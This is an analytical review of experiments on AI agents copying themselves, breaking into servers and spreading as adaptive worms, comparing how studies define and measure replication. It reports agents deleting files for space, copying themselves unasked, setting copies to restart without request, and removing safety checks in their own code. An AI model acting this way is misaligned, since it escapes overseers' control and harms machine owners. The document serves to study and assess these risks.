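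The researchers also tested the Qwen2.5-72B agent in harder conditions. When the target lacked essential software, the agent installed it, and when the disk was too full, it deleted existing files to make room. These are individual successful runs, so they show that such behaviour is possible but give little evidence of how common it is. The researchers also reported one case in which an agent copied itself without being explicitly told to, which is relevant to whether agents tend to copy themselves.

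### The file-copying objection

One objection to these results is that they show only file copying, described in dramatic terms. The agent had a folder containing everything it needed, a place to put the copy, and instructions from the researchers to make one. An ordinary script could do the same without a language model. The 2024 abstract, by contrast, warns that such systems could take over more devices, form an "AI species" and collude against humans, but the trials tested none of these possibilities.

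Pan and colleagues reply in their 2025 paper that the agent had to do more than copy and paste, because the copy had to run and respond. The trial records support this. A successful run could take more than 30 steps, and much of the work was recovering from errors. An agent built on Llama3.3-70B-Instruct overcame around 90% of the obstacles it met. A script would stop at the first missing program unless its author had foreseen the problem. Still, this is ordinary work for a system administrator, and nobody was defending the machine the agents worked on.

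The copy could also copy itself again, unlike a stand-in installed only to answer questions. In the 2024 study, the team told agents to make a copy and then tell the copy to replicate itself, and agents on both models succeeded at least once.

They also reply that AI developers had reported that models could not copy themselves. OpenAI and Google had tested models that generally ranked well above the two in the 2024 study, and had concluded that these could complete only some of the steps of replication. If copying were trivial, it would be strange for stronger models to be unable to do it. This is a good reason not to be reassured by the developers' results, but it does not make the Fudan copies any more dangerous.

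### How tests reach opposite verdicts

Pan and colleagues largely attribute the difference to the harness. They say they followed the developers' method and changed only how the harness guided the model's planning, and they argue that the earlier evaluations had not brought out the models' full ability. This explanation is plausible, since a better harness raises scores on other tasks too, but it is hard to confirm because the developers had not released enough detail about their harnesses for outsiders to repeat the tests. The Fudan team released its own harness in 2025.

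The tasks also differed. OpenAI and Google were testing closed models, so they used stand-ins for the agents' own models. One of OpenAI's tasks was to install Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, and make it available through a specific kind of interface. In several runs, the agent installed an easier model instead and left major parts of the task undone. OpenAI counted these runs as failures, though they might have passed a test that required only some working model. The Fudan agents already had a launch program for their own model in the folder. The studies differed in models, harness and task, so nobody can say how much each mattered.

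RepliBench came out about a month after the second Fudan paper. Black and colleagues concluded that the frontier models they tested did not pose a credible threat of self-replication, while Pan and colleagues had found that 11 mostly weaker models could already replicate. The two conclusions are compatible because the two groups use "replication" to mean different things. The next table applies four definitions to the same event, a successful run in the 2024 Fudan trials.

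| Definition | What it requires | Did the 2024 Fudan runs meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | A separate running copy with the same functions | Yes |
| AISI's four parts | Obtaining weights and a computer, installing a copy, keeping it running | Only the installation |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation (Kinniment and colleagues) | Earning money, buying computing power, spreading to new machines, changing strategy | No, apart from some adapting to errors |
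| One route to the top risk level in OpenAI's 2023 framework | Surviving profitably and replicating outside the laboratory with little instruction | No |

The "red line" in the 2024 title can also be read in more than one way. In a statement quoted in the 2025 paper, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and others say that AI systems should be able to replicate or upgrade themselves only if people have expressly approved it and are helping. The Fudan agents had no help once a trial started, but they had approval, because the researchers had asked for the copy. For someone who worries mainly about ability, the agents crossed the line, at least in a weak sense. Someone who worries about unapproved copying needs evidence of propensity, which is why *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) objects to treating a high success rate as a measure of risk.

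### An attempt to define levels

A graded scale might show these differences, which yes-or-no verdicts hide. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) proposes two scales from 0 to 5, one for how far a copy spreads and one for how well it persists. On the first scale, copying a file within the same folder is level 0, starting a new process on the same machine is level 1, copying to a neighbouring container is level 2, and reaching a remote machine is level 3. The main Fudan trials of 2024 would be at level 1 and those of 2025 at level 2.

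The scale is more useful than the benchmark that came with it. The benchmark's five tasks reach only level 2 on each scale. Eight models attempted all five tasks and passed 26 of the 40 model-task combinations. An agent can pass several of the tasks with a harmless program in place of a copy of itself. The containers had about one gigabyte of disk space, far too little for the weights of any model tested, so an agent could copy at most its harness.

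The overall score is also hard to interpret, because it combines success with speed, stealth and use of resources. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two of the five tasks but tied for first with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which passed all five. Gemini 2.5 Pro also passed all five but came last. The tasks each model passed are a better guide to whether it can copy itself.

### Spreading across machines with no locks

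A more recent test required agents to spread further. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic studied whether open-weight models could copy themselves across cheap household devices such as television boxes. Shutting down a single data centre would not stop copies on such devices.

The team simulated a network of eight cloud computers that behaved like Android devices. It placed an agent on one of them and told it to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. No other open-weight model in the test completed every step. Smaller models could do many of the steps separately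 but made mistakes when they had to combine them. The same gap between scores on separate steps and performance on the whole sequence makes RepliBench hard to interpret.

Small models could leave notes for the copies that came after them, so the agents' attempts in this test were not independent. With these notes, their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to a peak of 84% in a later one. A calculation that repeatedly multiplied the first-generation rate would therefore underestimate how far such a system could spread.

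In a separate hardware experiment, the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 television boxes, which cost about $55 each and had too little memory to hold the model alone. The model ran, but slowly. A copy may therefore not always need a machine with data-centre processors, but the researchers divided the model themselves, so the result doesn't show that an agent could do this. In another test, a 9-billion-parameter model got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware.

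Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. The forecast is for a test they describe as simplified. A small model that reached that level would still have to get into devices that are not open to it, and Zhou and Freeman say only that working replicators "may be possible soon after".

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, dismissed the study as "engineered to succeed", according to Nolan. He pointed out that the researchers had told the agents to spread, that their own testing software had launched the AI programs, and that the target machines required no login. He added that, even so, the experiment had not demonstrated its headline claim.

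He is right that small models did not complete the sequence. His objection that the agents were told to spread is weaker, because a capability test has to tell the agent what to do. Every test has to start the original agent somehow, but if the launching software also started the copies, the agents did less of the work than the results suggest. The most serious limitation for anyone who wants to know about real devices is that the target machines required no login. To remove it, researchers have to lock those machines and make the agent find its own way in, as Air and colleagues and a later Fudan study did.

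## Trials in which agents broke in and copied themselves

In a May 2026 study by Palisade Research, a lab that studies security risks from AI agents, Air and colleagues told agents to break into a server, take it over and get a language model running there. News outlets reported that AI could copy itself by hacking, and that its success rate had risen from 6% to 81% in a year. The paper supports both statements, but for different models. The agents that copied themselves succeeded in at most a third of runs, and the agents that reached 81% installed another company's model.

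### The set-up

Most runs used two containers, joined by a closed network, on a single server with data-centre graphics processors. The agent started in one container. The other held a small web application that the team had written with one deliberate flaw and no defences. The agent received one set of instructions, which named the target and gave its address but did not mention the flaw, and then worked without human help.

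The agent first had to find the flaw and use it to gain full administrative control of the target. Then it had to get the weights onto the target, install the software that runs them, and check that the model answered. The team recorded eight milestones, four for the break-in and four for the copying, so the results show how far the failed runs got.

The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* gives the number of targets as three, but the paper describes four. Each was an application with a different kind of flaw that is common in real websites, such as a mistake in checking who a user is or in handling what a user types. Three of them formed a chain. The team added the fourth as a substitute for the third, which agents often refused to attack, apparently because of its name. The comparison between models used only the first target.

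The paper tabulates 1,153 attempts, and agents refused in 517 of them. The other 636 produced 94 working copies. Qwen agents made 45 of these by copying themselves, and Claude or GPT agents made the other 49 by installing a Qwen model.

### Breaking in was the easier half

These are the results for the first target, with refusals left out.

| Model | Weights it installed | Runs | Took control of the target | Left a working copy |
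|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 47 | 30 (64%) | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own | 25 | 9 (36%) | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 31 | 25 (81%) | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 48 | 28 (58%) | 16 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 36 (100%) | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 37 | 37 (100%) | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 35 (97%) | 29 (81%) |
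| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 45 (96%) | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 85 | 77 (91%) | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 34 (94%) | 12 (33%) |

Every closed model took control of the target in more than 90% of runs, including the two models that never produced a working copy. GPT-5.1 gained control 77 times and transferred the weights 22 times, but it started the copied model only once, and that copy did not respond. So for the closed models, the last column mostly measures skill at installing a large model on an unfamiliar machine.

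GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B both have an overall success rate of 33%, and the paper says that the small open-weight model "matches" the closed one. GPT-5.4 nearly always broke in and left a working copy on 35% of the machines it controlled, while Qwen3.6-27B broke in much less often but left a copy on 57% of the machines it controlled.

The two rates are equal, but they come from tasks of different difficulty, so they don't show that the Qwen model is better at copying. It only had to set up its own 27 billion parameters on one graphics processor, while GPT-5.4 had to set up a model with 122 billion on two. The harnesses also differed. The Qwen agents handed the copying to a second agent, while the closed models did the whole job in one session.

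According to the paper's conclusion, Qwen3.6-27B runs on consumer hardware. This claim is based on Epoch AI's threshold for the size of model that a high-end home graphics card can hold, but all the trials used data-centre processors.

### Whose weights the agent installed

Air and colleagues tested Claude and GPT on installing Qwen3.5-122B-A10B as a stand-in for themselves, while the Qwen agents copied their own weights.

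The paper's abstract reports the two results separately, but news coverage largely dropped this distinction. Min (2026), in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*, wrote that AI models can break into computers, copy themselves and use the copies to attack further machines. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes language models copying "their own parameters" onto the machines they had hacked. Both descriptions fit the Qwen agents but not Claude or GPT. The Decoder explains the difference, but only after an opening that puts the 81% figure next to an account of an agent copying its own weights.

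OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already used stand-ins, and so had METR (GPT-J, an older open-weight model), according to a comparison of tests in Fudan University's *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*. The comparison also shows that OpenAI's tasks did not require the agent to copy a harness.

When Opus 4.6 succeeds, it leaves behind a stand-in, a Qwen model that succeeded in only 19% of attempts on the same target, compared with 81% for Opus. If those rates held for the next machine too, a chain of two would work in about 15% of attempts (0.81 × 0.19), compared with about 65% if Opus could copy itself. An estimate of how fast such agents might spread therefore has to use the stand-in's success rate from the second step onwards, and it is worth checking whether the public simulator that Palisade built from its results does so.

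In a minority of successful runs, the agent downloaded the Qwen model from a public website instead of copying the weights from its own machine. Nobody had suggested this, and the agent worked out for itself that the model was available there. Air and colleagues saw this most often with Opus 4.6. Breaking into a computer and installing a free model hardly counts as replication.

Treating the closed models' results as an upper bound for future open-weight models, as Air and colleagues do, is also problematic because an open-weight model as capable as Opus 4.6 would have to install itself. The strongest open-weight models tend to be much larger than Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, so the task would be harder than it was for Opus 4.6, since moving the model would take longer and the target would need more processors.

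Air and colleagues acknowledge that hardware is a problem for closed systems that escape, and point out that small models are improving quickly. Their results lend some support to the second point. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B left a working copy in 4 of 31 runs, while its predecessor of the same size left none in 25.

### From 6% to 81%

The claimed rise from 6% to 81% in a year compares two of Anthropic's Claude Opus models on one target with one flaw. Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 29 of 36. The Decoder gives the starting figure as 6% in its text and "around 5 percent" in a caption, but both refer to the same 5.6% result.

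Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 were released nine months apart. The team tested the older models as a comparison for the newer ones, so the figures compare generations of models and do not come from a trial repeated over a year. The figures also exclude runs in which the model refused. Opus 4 never refused and Opus 4.6 refused four times, so the rise is from 6% to 72% when every run is counted.

Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 had only 36 runs each, but the gap between their success rates is far too large to be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 2% to 18% for Opus 4 and from 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6. Most of the rise came after Opus 4.5, from November 2025, which succeeded in 16% of runs. OpenAI's models followed a similar pattern with lower success rates. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, and GPT-5.4, from March 2026, reached 33%.

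The Decoder reports that the researchers link the jump to progress in hacking and coding. On this target none of it can have come from hacking, because Opus 4 already took control every time. What changed was the copying:

- **Opus 4** usually failed to get the weights across, and did so in only 8 of its 36 runs.
- **Opus 4.5** got them across in 32 of 37 runs and started the model in 26, but in only 6 did the model answer.
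- **Opus 4.6** got them across in 35 of 36 runs, started the model in 34 and got an answer in 29.

Software for running large models changes quickly, so some of the older models' failures may be due more to outdated knowledge than to a lack of skill. A harder target might also have revealed progress in hacking and kept Opus 4.6 well below 81%.

### Copies that made further copies

A copy that answers a question may still be unable to do what the original did. Air and colleagues tested this in two ways.

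In the first, the researchers saved the state of a machine after an agent had copied itself there, started an agent on the saved copy, and told it to attack a new target. They did this for two further steps with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The agent succeeded in 19% of runs at the first step, 9% (10 of 114) at the second and 6% (6 of 94) at the third. The "6–19%" in the paper's abstract is the spread of these three rates, not a range of uncertainty.

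Air and colleagues conclude that the copies mostly kept the agent's abilities. This is true of breaking in, as the share of runs that took control rose from 64% to 94% and then 96%. But among the runs that took control, the share that left a working copy fell from 30% at the first step to 9% at the second and 7% at the third. The weights were identical, so the model itself should not have been any weaker. However, each later agent started on a machine that another agent had set up in its own way, and it faced a different target. The trial's design can't separate the effects of these two differences.

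Saving the successes also let the team avoid the low odds of completing a full chain in one run. If the three success rates are independent, about one run in a thousand would complete all three steps from a fresh start. An agent spreading in the real world would have some of the same advantage, because a working copy can try the next machine more than once.

In a variation on this test, the agent, rather than the team's software, had to launch the next attacker. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B left a working copy in 2 of 32 such runs and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in 1 of 16, or about 6% for each. Air and colleagues call this close to the usual rates, which were 19% and 13%. That seems generous, though three successes are too few to show whether the rates really differ.

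The second test used no containers or saved states. The team rented four cloud computers, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian one with a single set of instructions. (The Decoder places the start in the United States in one caption.) The other three each ran an application with a different flaw and had their own login details. The agent broke into the next machine, copied its own weights, harness and instructions there, and started the copy, which did the same to the machine after that. Without anyone intervening, the three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each; The Decoder gives about 50. The team then stopped the experiment while the last copy was still running.

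This run shows that the earlier results did not depend on containers or on the team restarting the agent at each step. The distances between the machines make little technical difference, since data can be sent abroad as easily as across a city. They would matter more to authorities trying to shut the machines down, because each machine would be under a different legal system.

The paper reports this one completed chain and gives no success rate for it, so the result is good evidence that such a chain can happen but almost no evidence of how often it would. If the model's 33% success rate on the first target held at every hop, it would complete three hops in a row about 4% of the time.

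### The Nuwa Project

The Fudan group later also tested agents on machines that they could not simply sign in to. In its 2026 preprint on the Nuwa Project, agents built on two models started on one server and had to spread to two others by exploiting one known flaw. Each run was limited to 160 steps and three hours.

The three-hour time limit is fairly generous, since two hops take about an hour and 50 minutes at the pace of Palisade's chain across four countries. The agent could reach the step limit first. In Pan and colleagues' 2025 trials, a successful run could take more than 30 steps without any break-in, so an agent that has to break into two servers and install a copy on each has limited room for mistakes.

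Relying on one flaw makes runs easier to compare, but it limits what a success can show about hacking. An agent that has found and used the flaw once has little left to discover the second time, and a known flaw may already appear in the model's training data. Palisade's chain, which has a different flaw on each machine, better tests whether an agent can adapt, while the Nuwa design is more useful for testing whether an agent can repeat the copying within a fixed budget.

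*Science of Frontier AI Risk Evaluation and Discovery*, a research agenda from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, which is run at Fudan, advises researchers against writing simply that a model can self-replicate. It asks them to report the model, harness, environment, task and budget along with the success rate, and to state separately which risk they infer and on what assumptions. Palisade's headline result would be much harder to misunderstand if it were reported this way, for example as "Claude Opus 4.6, told to attack a named server with one planted flaw and no defences, got a Qwen model running on the server in 29 of the 36 runs in which Claude did not refuse."

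### Objections to the trials

The most obvious objection is that the researchers planted the flaws. Air and colleagues describe each one as an easy example of its kind. The targets had none of the filters, limits on repeated requests or intrusion detection that a company would normally use. Exploiting an application also gave the agent login details for the whole machine. This rarely happens with real web applications, so a real intruder would usually need to do more work to control the machine.

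Air and colleagues reply that these kinds of flaws turn up regularly in real software, that AI hacking is advancing separately, and that their main contribution is the copying that follows a break-in. Outside evidence supports the second point. The Decoder reports that models such as Anthropic's Mythos were already finding thousands of serious flaws in real software that the developers did not know about.

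The third point is harder to reconcile with the paper's claim to be new. Fudan's agents had already copied themselves to machines they could sign in to, and Fudan University lists among its earlier results a copy that made another copy. Palisade added the break-in, so the study is less new than the paper claims if the break-in was only a preliminary step. If the break-in was the new part, then how easy it was matters more than the paper acknowledges.

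A related objection is that the instructions told the agents which target to attack. In the four-country chain, the team had also arranged for the same address to lead to the next target from each machine. Air and colleagues say they named the targets to keep the experiment confined to them, and that the agent still had to find the flaw, choose how to use it and decide how to set up the copy. Their decision to name the targets is hard to fault, because an agent that chose its own on the open internet would be attacking strangers' computers.

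Still, the success rates all assume that somebody has already found a suitable machine. Air and colleagues expect that finding one would be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, since a target must be reachable, vulnerable and equipped with enough graphics processors, and few servers on the internet have those. They did not test this. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) uses a larger closed network to test spread without endangering outsiders.

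Some security specialists were unimpressed for another reason. They said the feat had been possible for months, and Palisade's data support this. Opus 4.5, about six months old when the paper appeared, succeeded in six of 37 runs, and Opus 4, about a year old, succeeded twice. Air and colleagues write that models could not complete every step "until recently" and that, to their knowledge, nobody had demonstrated the whole sequence before. These claims are compatible with the specialists' view. The paper also gives success rates, such as 6% for one model and 81% for another, whereas the specialists said only that the feat was possible.

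The experts Live Science consulted were more worried about criminals using AI agents to automate known hacking techniques than about AI getting out of control on its own. Air and colleagues at Palisade partly agree. The first of the two dangers they discuss is people deliberately releasing self-copying agents. They also say that an agent acting on its own initiative would face extra barriers, such as having to steal its own weights if it ran on a closed model.

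### What the full sequence adds

Palisade's milestones show one way agents can manage the separate steps but fail at the whole sequence, a problem AISI warned about with RepliBench. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B took control of the first target in 30 runs. In 15 of them, the second agent, which was supposed to do the copying, never started. Twelve runs went on to find the weights, nine transferred them, and all nine ended with a working copy.

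A separate hacking test would have counted all 30 runs as successes, and a separate copying test would have started with the agent already in control, as the earlier Fudan trials did. Neither test would have shown that half the runs failed between those two points. Runs also failed at this stage on the later targets, where the second agent started in 57 of 107 runs and then in 29 of 90.

The stage where runs most often fail also varies by model. Qwen3.6-27B started its second agent in 27 of 28 runs and transferred the weights in all 27, but it started the model in only 16. Developers can judge how close a model is to completing the sequence better from these stage results than from the final percentage, because fixing one weak stage can raise that percentage a great deal.

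Air and colleagues attribute most failures after the handover to transfers that timed out or agents that ran out of context, the amount of text a model can take in at once. They say these failures were typically not due to limits in capability, though that depends on how capability is defined. The team had not tuned its harnesses for the task, and a better harness might well fix such problems with little effort. But an agent that fills its context before finishing has failed at managing a long task, which is a large part of what these trials test.

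The low rates for single runs can also understate the risk from repeated attempts. RepliBench reports pass@10, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, while Palisade reports success per run. If attempts are independent, Opus 4's 5.6% per run corresponds to a pass@10 of about 44%, and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's 19% to about 88%. An attacker who could keep trying against an undefended server would probably get a copy running with either model. On a watched server, the first failure might alert the owner before the attacker could try again.

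Palisade's trials cover more of AISI's four parts than the Fudan trials of 2024 and 2025 did, because the agent had to break into the computer to gain control of it. They do not cover the last part, keeping the copy running, because the team counted a run as a success as soon as the new model answered.

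## A worm left to spread for a week in a closed network

Palisade gave its agents the address of the server to attack. In June 2026, researchers from the University of Toronto and three partner institutions published *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, which describes a trial in which the agent had to choose its own targets. They started the agent on one machine in a closed network with 33 others and left it to spread for seven days. They report that in an average run, the agent and its copies took control of about 23 of the 33 machines and copied themselves onto about 20.

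These copies included the harness but not the model, which ran on processors that the researchers had set up outside the network. The team tested separately whether the agent could install the model too.

### Fixed and adaptive worms

A conventional worm uses attack methods that its creators chose before releasing it. WannaCry infected more than 300,000 machines in 150 countries in 2017, according to The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026). It relied on one major flaw, while some worms carried several methods of attack. A worm could not infect a machine that had none of the flaws the worm was built to exploit, so defenders could stop the worm by fixing those flaws.

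The Toronto team asked whether an agent could control a worm that has no such list. Such a worm would examine each machine, guess at its weaknesses, try an attack, and change its approach if the attack failed. *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (Page, 2026) describes these as decisions that human hackers traditionally make. Skilled hackers tailor attacks to particular systems, but this is slow and expensive, so they tend to reserve it for valuable targets. An adaptive worm could tailor its attacks to every machine it reached.

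Nicolas Papernot, who led the team, told The New York Times that no single software fix would protect devices from such a worm. This is true of a whole network, where each machine may have a different weakness. Patching still helps, because a machine is safe if its owner has removed every weakness the worm can exploit. But some weaknesses have no patch. The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* gives weak passwords and careless configuration as examples.

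### The test network

The 33 targets were virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a few physical servers. They imitated a company's network, with 25 Linux machines, four Windows machines and four small devices such as a printer and a camera. The researchers planted at least one weakness in each. Some weaknesses were published flaws in particular programs, and others were common mistakes such as unchanged default passwords.

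The agent started without knowing the layout of the network, which systems the machines ran or what security flaws they had. A takeover counted only if the agent gained full administrative control. This criterion is stricter than necessary, since a worm can often copy itself with fewer privileges.

The model was an open-weight one from 2025 that fits on a single data-centre graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The researchers did not retrain it, and they withheld its name and much of the harness's design. They ran the trial 15 times. The agents could edit their own code, which could make their logs unreliable, so the researchers also inspected the machines directly for signs of a takeover or a running copy.

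### How far it spread

| Stage | Average per run | Share of the 33 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the planted weakness | 31.3 | 95% |
| Took full control | 23.1 | 70% |
| Started a copy | 20.4 | 62% |

Copies made further copies for five generations in an average run. Two of the 15 runs reached a seventh generation.

The worm took over an average of 23.1 of the 33 machines, or 70%, but most news coverage gave a higher figure. The researchers wrote that the worm had exploited 73.8% of the network, and TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* repeated this. That percentage is based on only the 31.3 machines whose weakness the agents had identified. The researchers calculated their next figure, 61.8% for copies, from all 33 machines, so the drop between the two percentages looks larger than it was. A setup error made one machine impossible to break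 into in ten of the runs, but allowing for that raises the takeover rate only to 71%.

The best evidence that the worm adapted comes from comparing its results on published flaws and careless configurations. Often someone has already posted code that exploits a published flaw, but careless configurations differ from machine to machine, so the agent has to work out an attack for itself. The agents identified the two kinds of weakness about equally often (80% and 83% of the time). After identifying a weakness, they took control in 52% of attempts on published flaws and 55% on careless configurations. An agent that could only replay known attacks should have done much worse on careless configurations.

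The researchers did not release on the same network a conventional worm with a large library of known attacks, so nobody knows how much of the spread required a language model. Such a worm might have taken over many of the machines with published flaws, and probably faster.

The researchers also credit the harness with much of the result. Earlier evaluations had judged models of this size too weak for such attacks, but the researchers argue that the models mainly lacked the right information at the right moment. Agents started a copy on 88% of the machines they controlled. That is well above the rates in most of Palisade's trials, but the tasks were different. These agents did not have to install a model, and they were given software for the copying, which the researchers wrote after seeing agents fail without it.

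### Why unreliable attempts were enough

Most individual attempts to take over a machine failed. The researchers give a success rate of 44%, but their results for each machine add up to 337 takeovers in 996 attempts, or 34%. They average some of their rates over machines, so that the hardest machines, where most of the failures occurred, count no more than the others. This probably explains the difference.

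In about two-thirds of the failures at the attack stage, the agent chose the right weakness and a suitable method but made a mistake in carrying it out. Another copy that attacked the same machine later might not repeat the mistake.

On one Linux server, for example, the agents succeeded in only 9 of 44 takeover attempts, or 20%. Copies left alone any machine that the worm already held, so the nine takeovers should have happened in nine different runs, which would mean the worm captured the server in 60% of the 15 runs. The retries were part of the trial, and no human decided when to make them.

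Retrying helped much less on the hardest machines. The worm broke into two servers only once each, in 49 and 54 attempts. At a success rate of about 2%, an agent needs around 35 attempts to have an even chance of breaking in, and the worm made fewer than four per run on either server. A failed attack could also leave the target program unresponsive, which spoiled the next attempt.

An accident showed how the same persistence makes a worm hard to stop. In one run, the researchers mistakenly included a file of administrator passwords with the agent's code, so they left that run out of their results. The copies found the passwords, shared them and spread rapidly. After 80 hours the researchers shut the copies down by hand but missed one. It still had the passwords, and the worm spread through the network a second time.

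In two other cases, an agent set its copy to restart if someone stopped it, although nobody had asked it to. This is a small part of keeping the copy running, the fourth part of AISI's definition. The researchers removed these restart setups when they found them, so the trial doesn't show how long the copies would have lasted.

Agents also edited their own code to get past obstacles. Several times, an agent removed a safety check that was preventing a new copy from starting. The researchers kept the worm inside the network with separate barriers on the underlying servers, which the agents did not control, and these barriers held throughout.

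### Running on captured computers

Printers, cameras and most laptops cannot run a model of this size. In the team's design, a copy on such a machine sends its prompts to a captured computer with a suitable graphics processor. If this works, each new infection costs the attacker nothing, and no AI company can stop the worm by closing an account. The design also makes small devices possible targets. The agents took over the four small devices in 50 of a possible 60 cases, compared with 31 of 60 for the four Windows machines.

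In Anthropic's October study, Zhou and Freeman instead required each small device to run its own working model. This is harder to achieve but would make the copies less dependent on a few powerful machines. eNCA's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026) describes the study as the latest in a series on AI and self-spreading malware.

Five of the 33 machines in the Toronto network represented computers with graphics processors, but they had none in the week-long runs. The researchers had 30 processors and wanted to run all 15 trials at once, so they pooled the processors outside the test network. Each copy of the worm sent its questions for the model back through the chain of earlier copies to the starting machine, which passed them to the pool. Switching off the starting machine would therefore have left every copy without a model. The researchers' claim that the worm has no single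 point of failure applies to the design, not to the runs that produced the headline numbers.

The team tested the missing step on the same five machines with real processors attached. It gave the agent administrator access, so the agent did not need to break in. In 22 of 32 attempts (69%), the agent installed a working model and started a copy that used it. When the copy could rely on a model elsewhere, the agent succeeded in 30 of 32 attempts (94%).

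The agents took over the five machines in 56 of the 65 cases where this was possible. At a 69% installation rate, an average complete run would have ended with the worm running its own model on roughly two or three of them. Retries would raise this number, but it would be lower if machines the agents had just broken into were harder to work on than those the researchers had handed over. Palisade's four-country chain shows that an agent can at least install its own model on machines it has just broken into.

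The shared processors also make the worm's speed hard to interpret. It took about five days to reach half the network, because each machine required hundreds of calls to the model. WannaCry and similar worms, which only replay a fixed attack, spread far faster. The number of captured machines rose at a roughly constant rate at first, though growth should speed up if each new copy spreads as quickly as the last. The shared processors may explain this, because they could handle only about ten requests at a time for each run, however many copies were waiting. A worm that gained processors as it spread might have accelerated, but the researchers point out that an attacker who began with a single processor could have been slower than their worm.

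### Newly published flaws

A worm that depended on its model's training data would go out of date. The team's network included three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The agents took control of these machines in 41 of 67 attempts (61%), a higher rate than on the network as a whole.

The network had no internet connection, and the researchers supplied the information about new flaws. For two of the three flaws, this was a single document that included publicly available instructions for the attack. The agents could apply new instructions to a real system, which is useful to an attacker, but they did not find the instructions or work out the attack from a warning alone. *A new AI-powered computer worm* (Goldman, 2026) overstates this result when it reports that the worm could read new advisories online in real time and figure out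 how to exploit the flaws on its own.

The researchers argue that such a worm could outpace most organisations' patching. That is plausible, because many organisations patch slowly. WannaCry exploited a flaw whose fix had been available for months. But human attackers are fast too, and began exploiting one of the three new flaws within ten hours of its publication. The worm's advantage would be that it could use a new flaw on many different machines without a person adapting the attack each time.

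### What the test network left out

Every machine in the network was vulnerable, whereas a real network also has well-maintained machines. The worm made about 66 takeover attempts per run. If only one machine in ten had been vulnerable and the agents had spread the same number of attempts evenly, six or seven attempts would have hit a vulnerable machine. That would have been enough for two or three takeovers in a week. The number could be higher, because a capable agent might give up on secure machines sooner. The trial was not designed to measure how well the agents search for vulnerable machines.

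The network was also flat, so every machine could contact every other. Many companies divide their networks so that an intruder on one machine can reach only a few others. The researchers call their layout a worst case and say on their website that even basic divisions would substantially limit the worm. This seems to conflict with Papernot's statement to The New York Times that only "a perfectly secure system" would be a defence.

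The targets had no antivirus software, active firewall or intrusion detection running, and nobody was watching. An average run included about 44 failed takeover attempts, any of which might have revealed the worm on a monitored network. If each failure had a 5% chance of alerting someone, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of at least one alert during the week would be about 90%. One alert would not necessarily end the outbreak, as the researchers found when they overlooked a single copy.

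The researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding and left out improvements that would have helped only with concealment. It left regular traces that monitoring software could detect, which a criminal would presumably try to avoid. The model was also far from the best available by the end of 2026. The trial therefore probably understates what a determined attacker could build, although it overstates how exposed a typical network is.

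### Whether the threat is "no longer theoretical"

The researchers conclude that self-sustaining AI-driven threats are "no longer theoretical". The evidence for adaptive spread is good. Agents running on a small, freely available model found their way through a varied network 15 times without help, attacking machines that needed different approaches. But "self-sustaining" overstates what the experiment showed, because the week-long worm ran on the researchers' processors and the installation test began after the break-in. The trial also provides little evidence about the threat to a defended company.

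Outside specialists mostly agreed about what the worm could do but disagreed about how much it matters. Gary McGraw, who heads an AI security non-profit, told Goldman that the result was "bigger than Mythos" because it showed that ordinary open-weight models are now good enough to run a worm. David Lie, a computer scientist at Toronto who had reviewed the paper, called it a "wake-up call" in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*. He added that defenders can use the same technology to find and fix weaknesses.

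Dan Lahav, the chief executive of Irregular, was more cautious, telling The New York Times that there is usually a meaningful gap between laboratory results and serious real-world damage, and that AI systems behave clumsily in ways that can set off defences. Many attempts in the Toronto data failed, which fits his description, but the data can't show whether those failures would have set off any defences.

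Jamieson O'Reilly, who founded a company that tests clients' security by attacking it, told Goldman that a worm running on its own model has to move very large files around a network, and that security teams could notice the traffic. He expects defenders' advantage to shrink as models get smaller. The week-long runs did not test whether security teams would notice such traffic, because the copies never had to carry the model.

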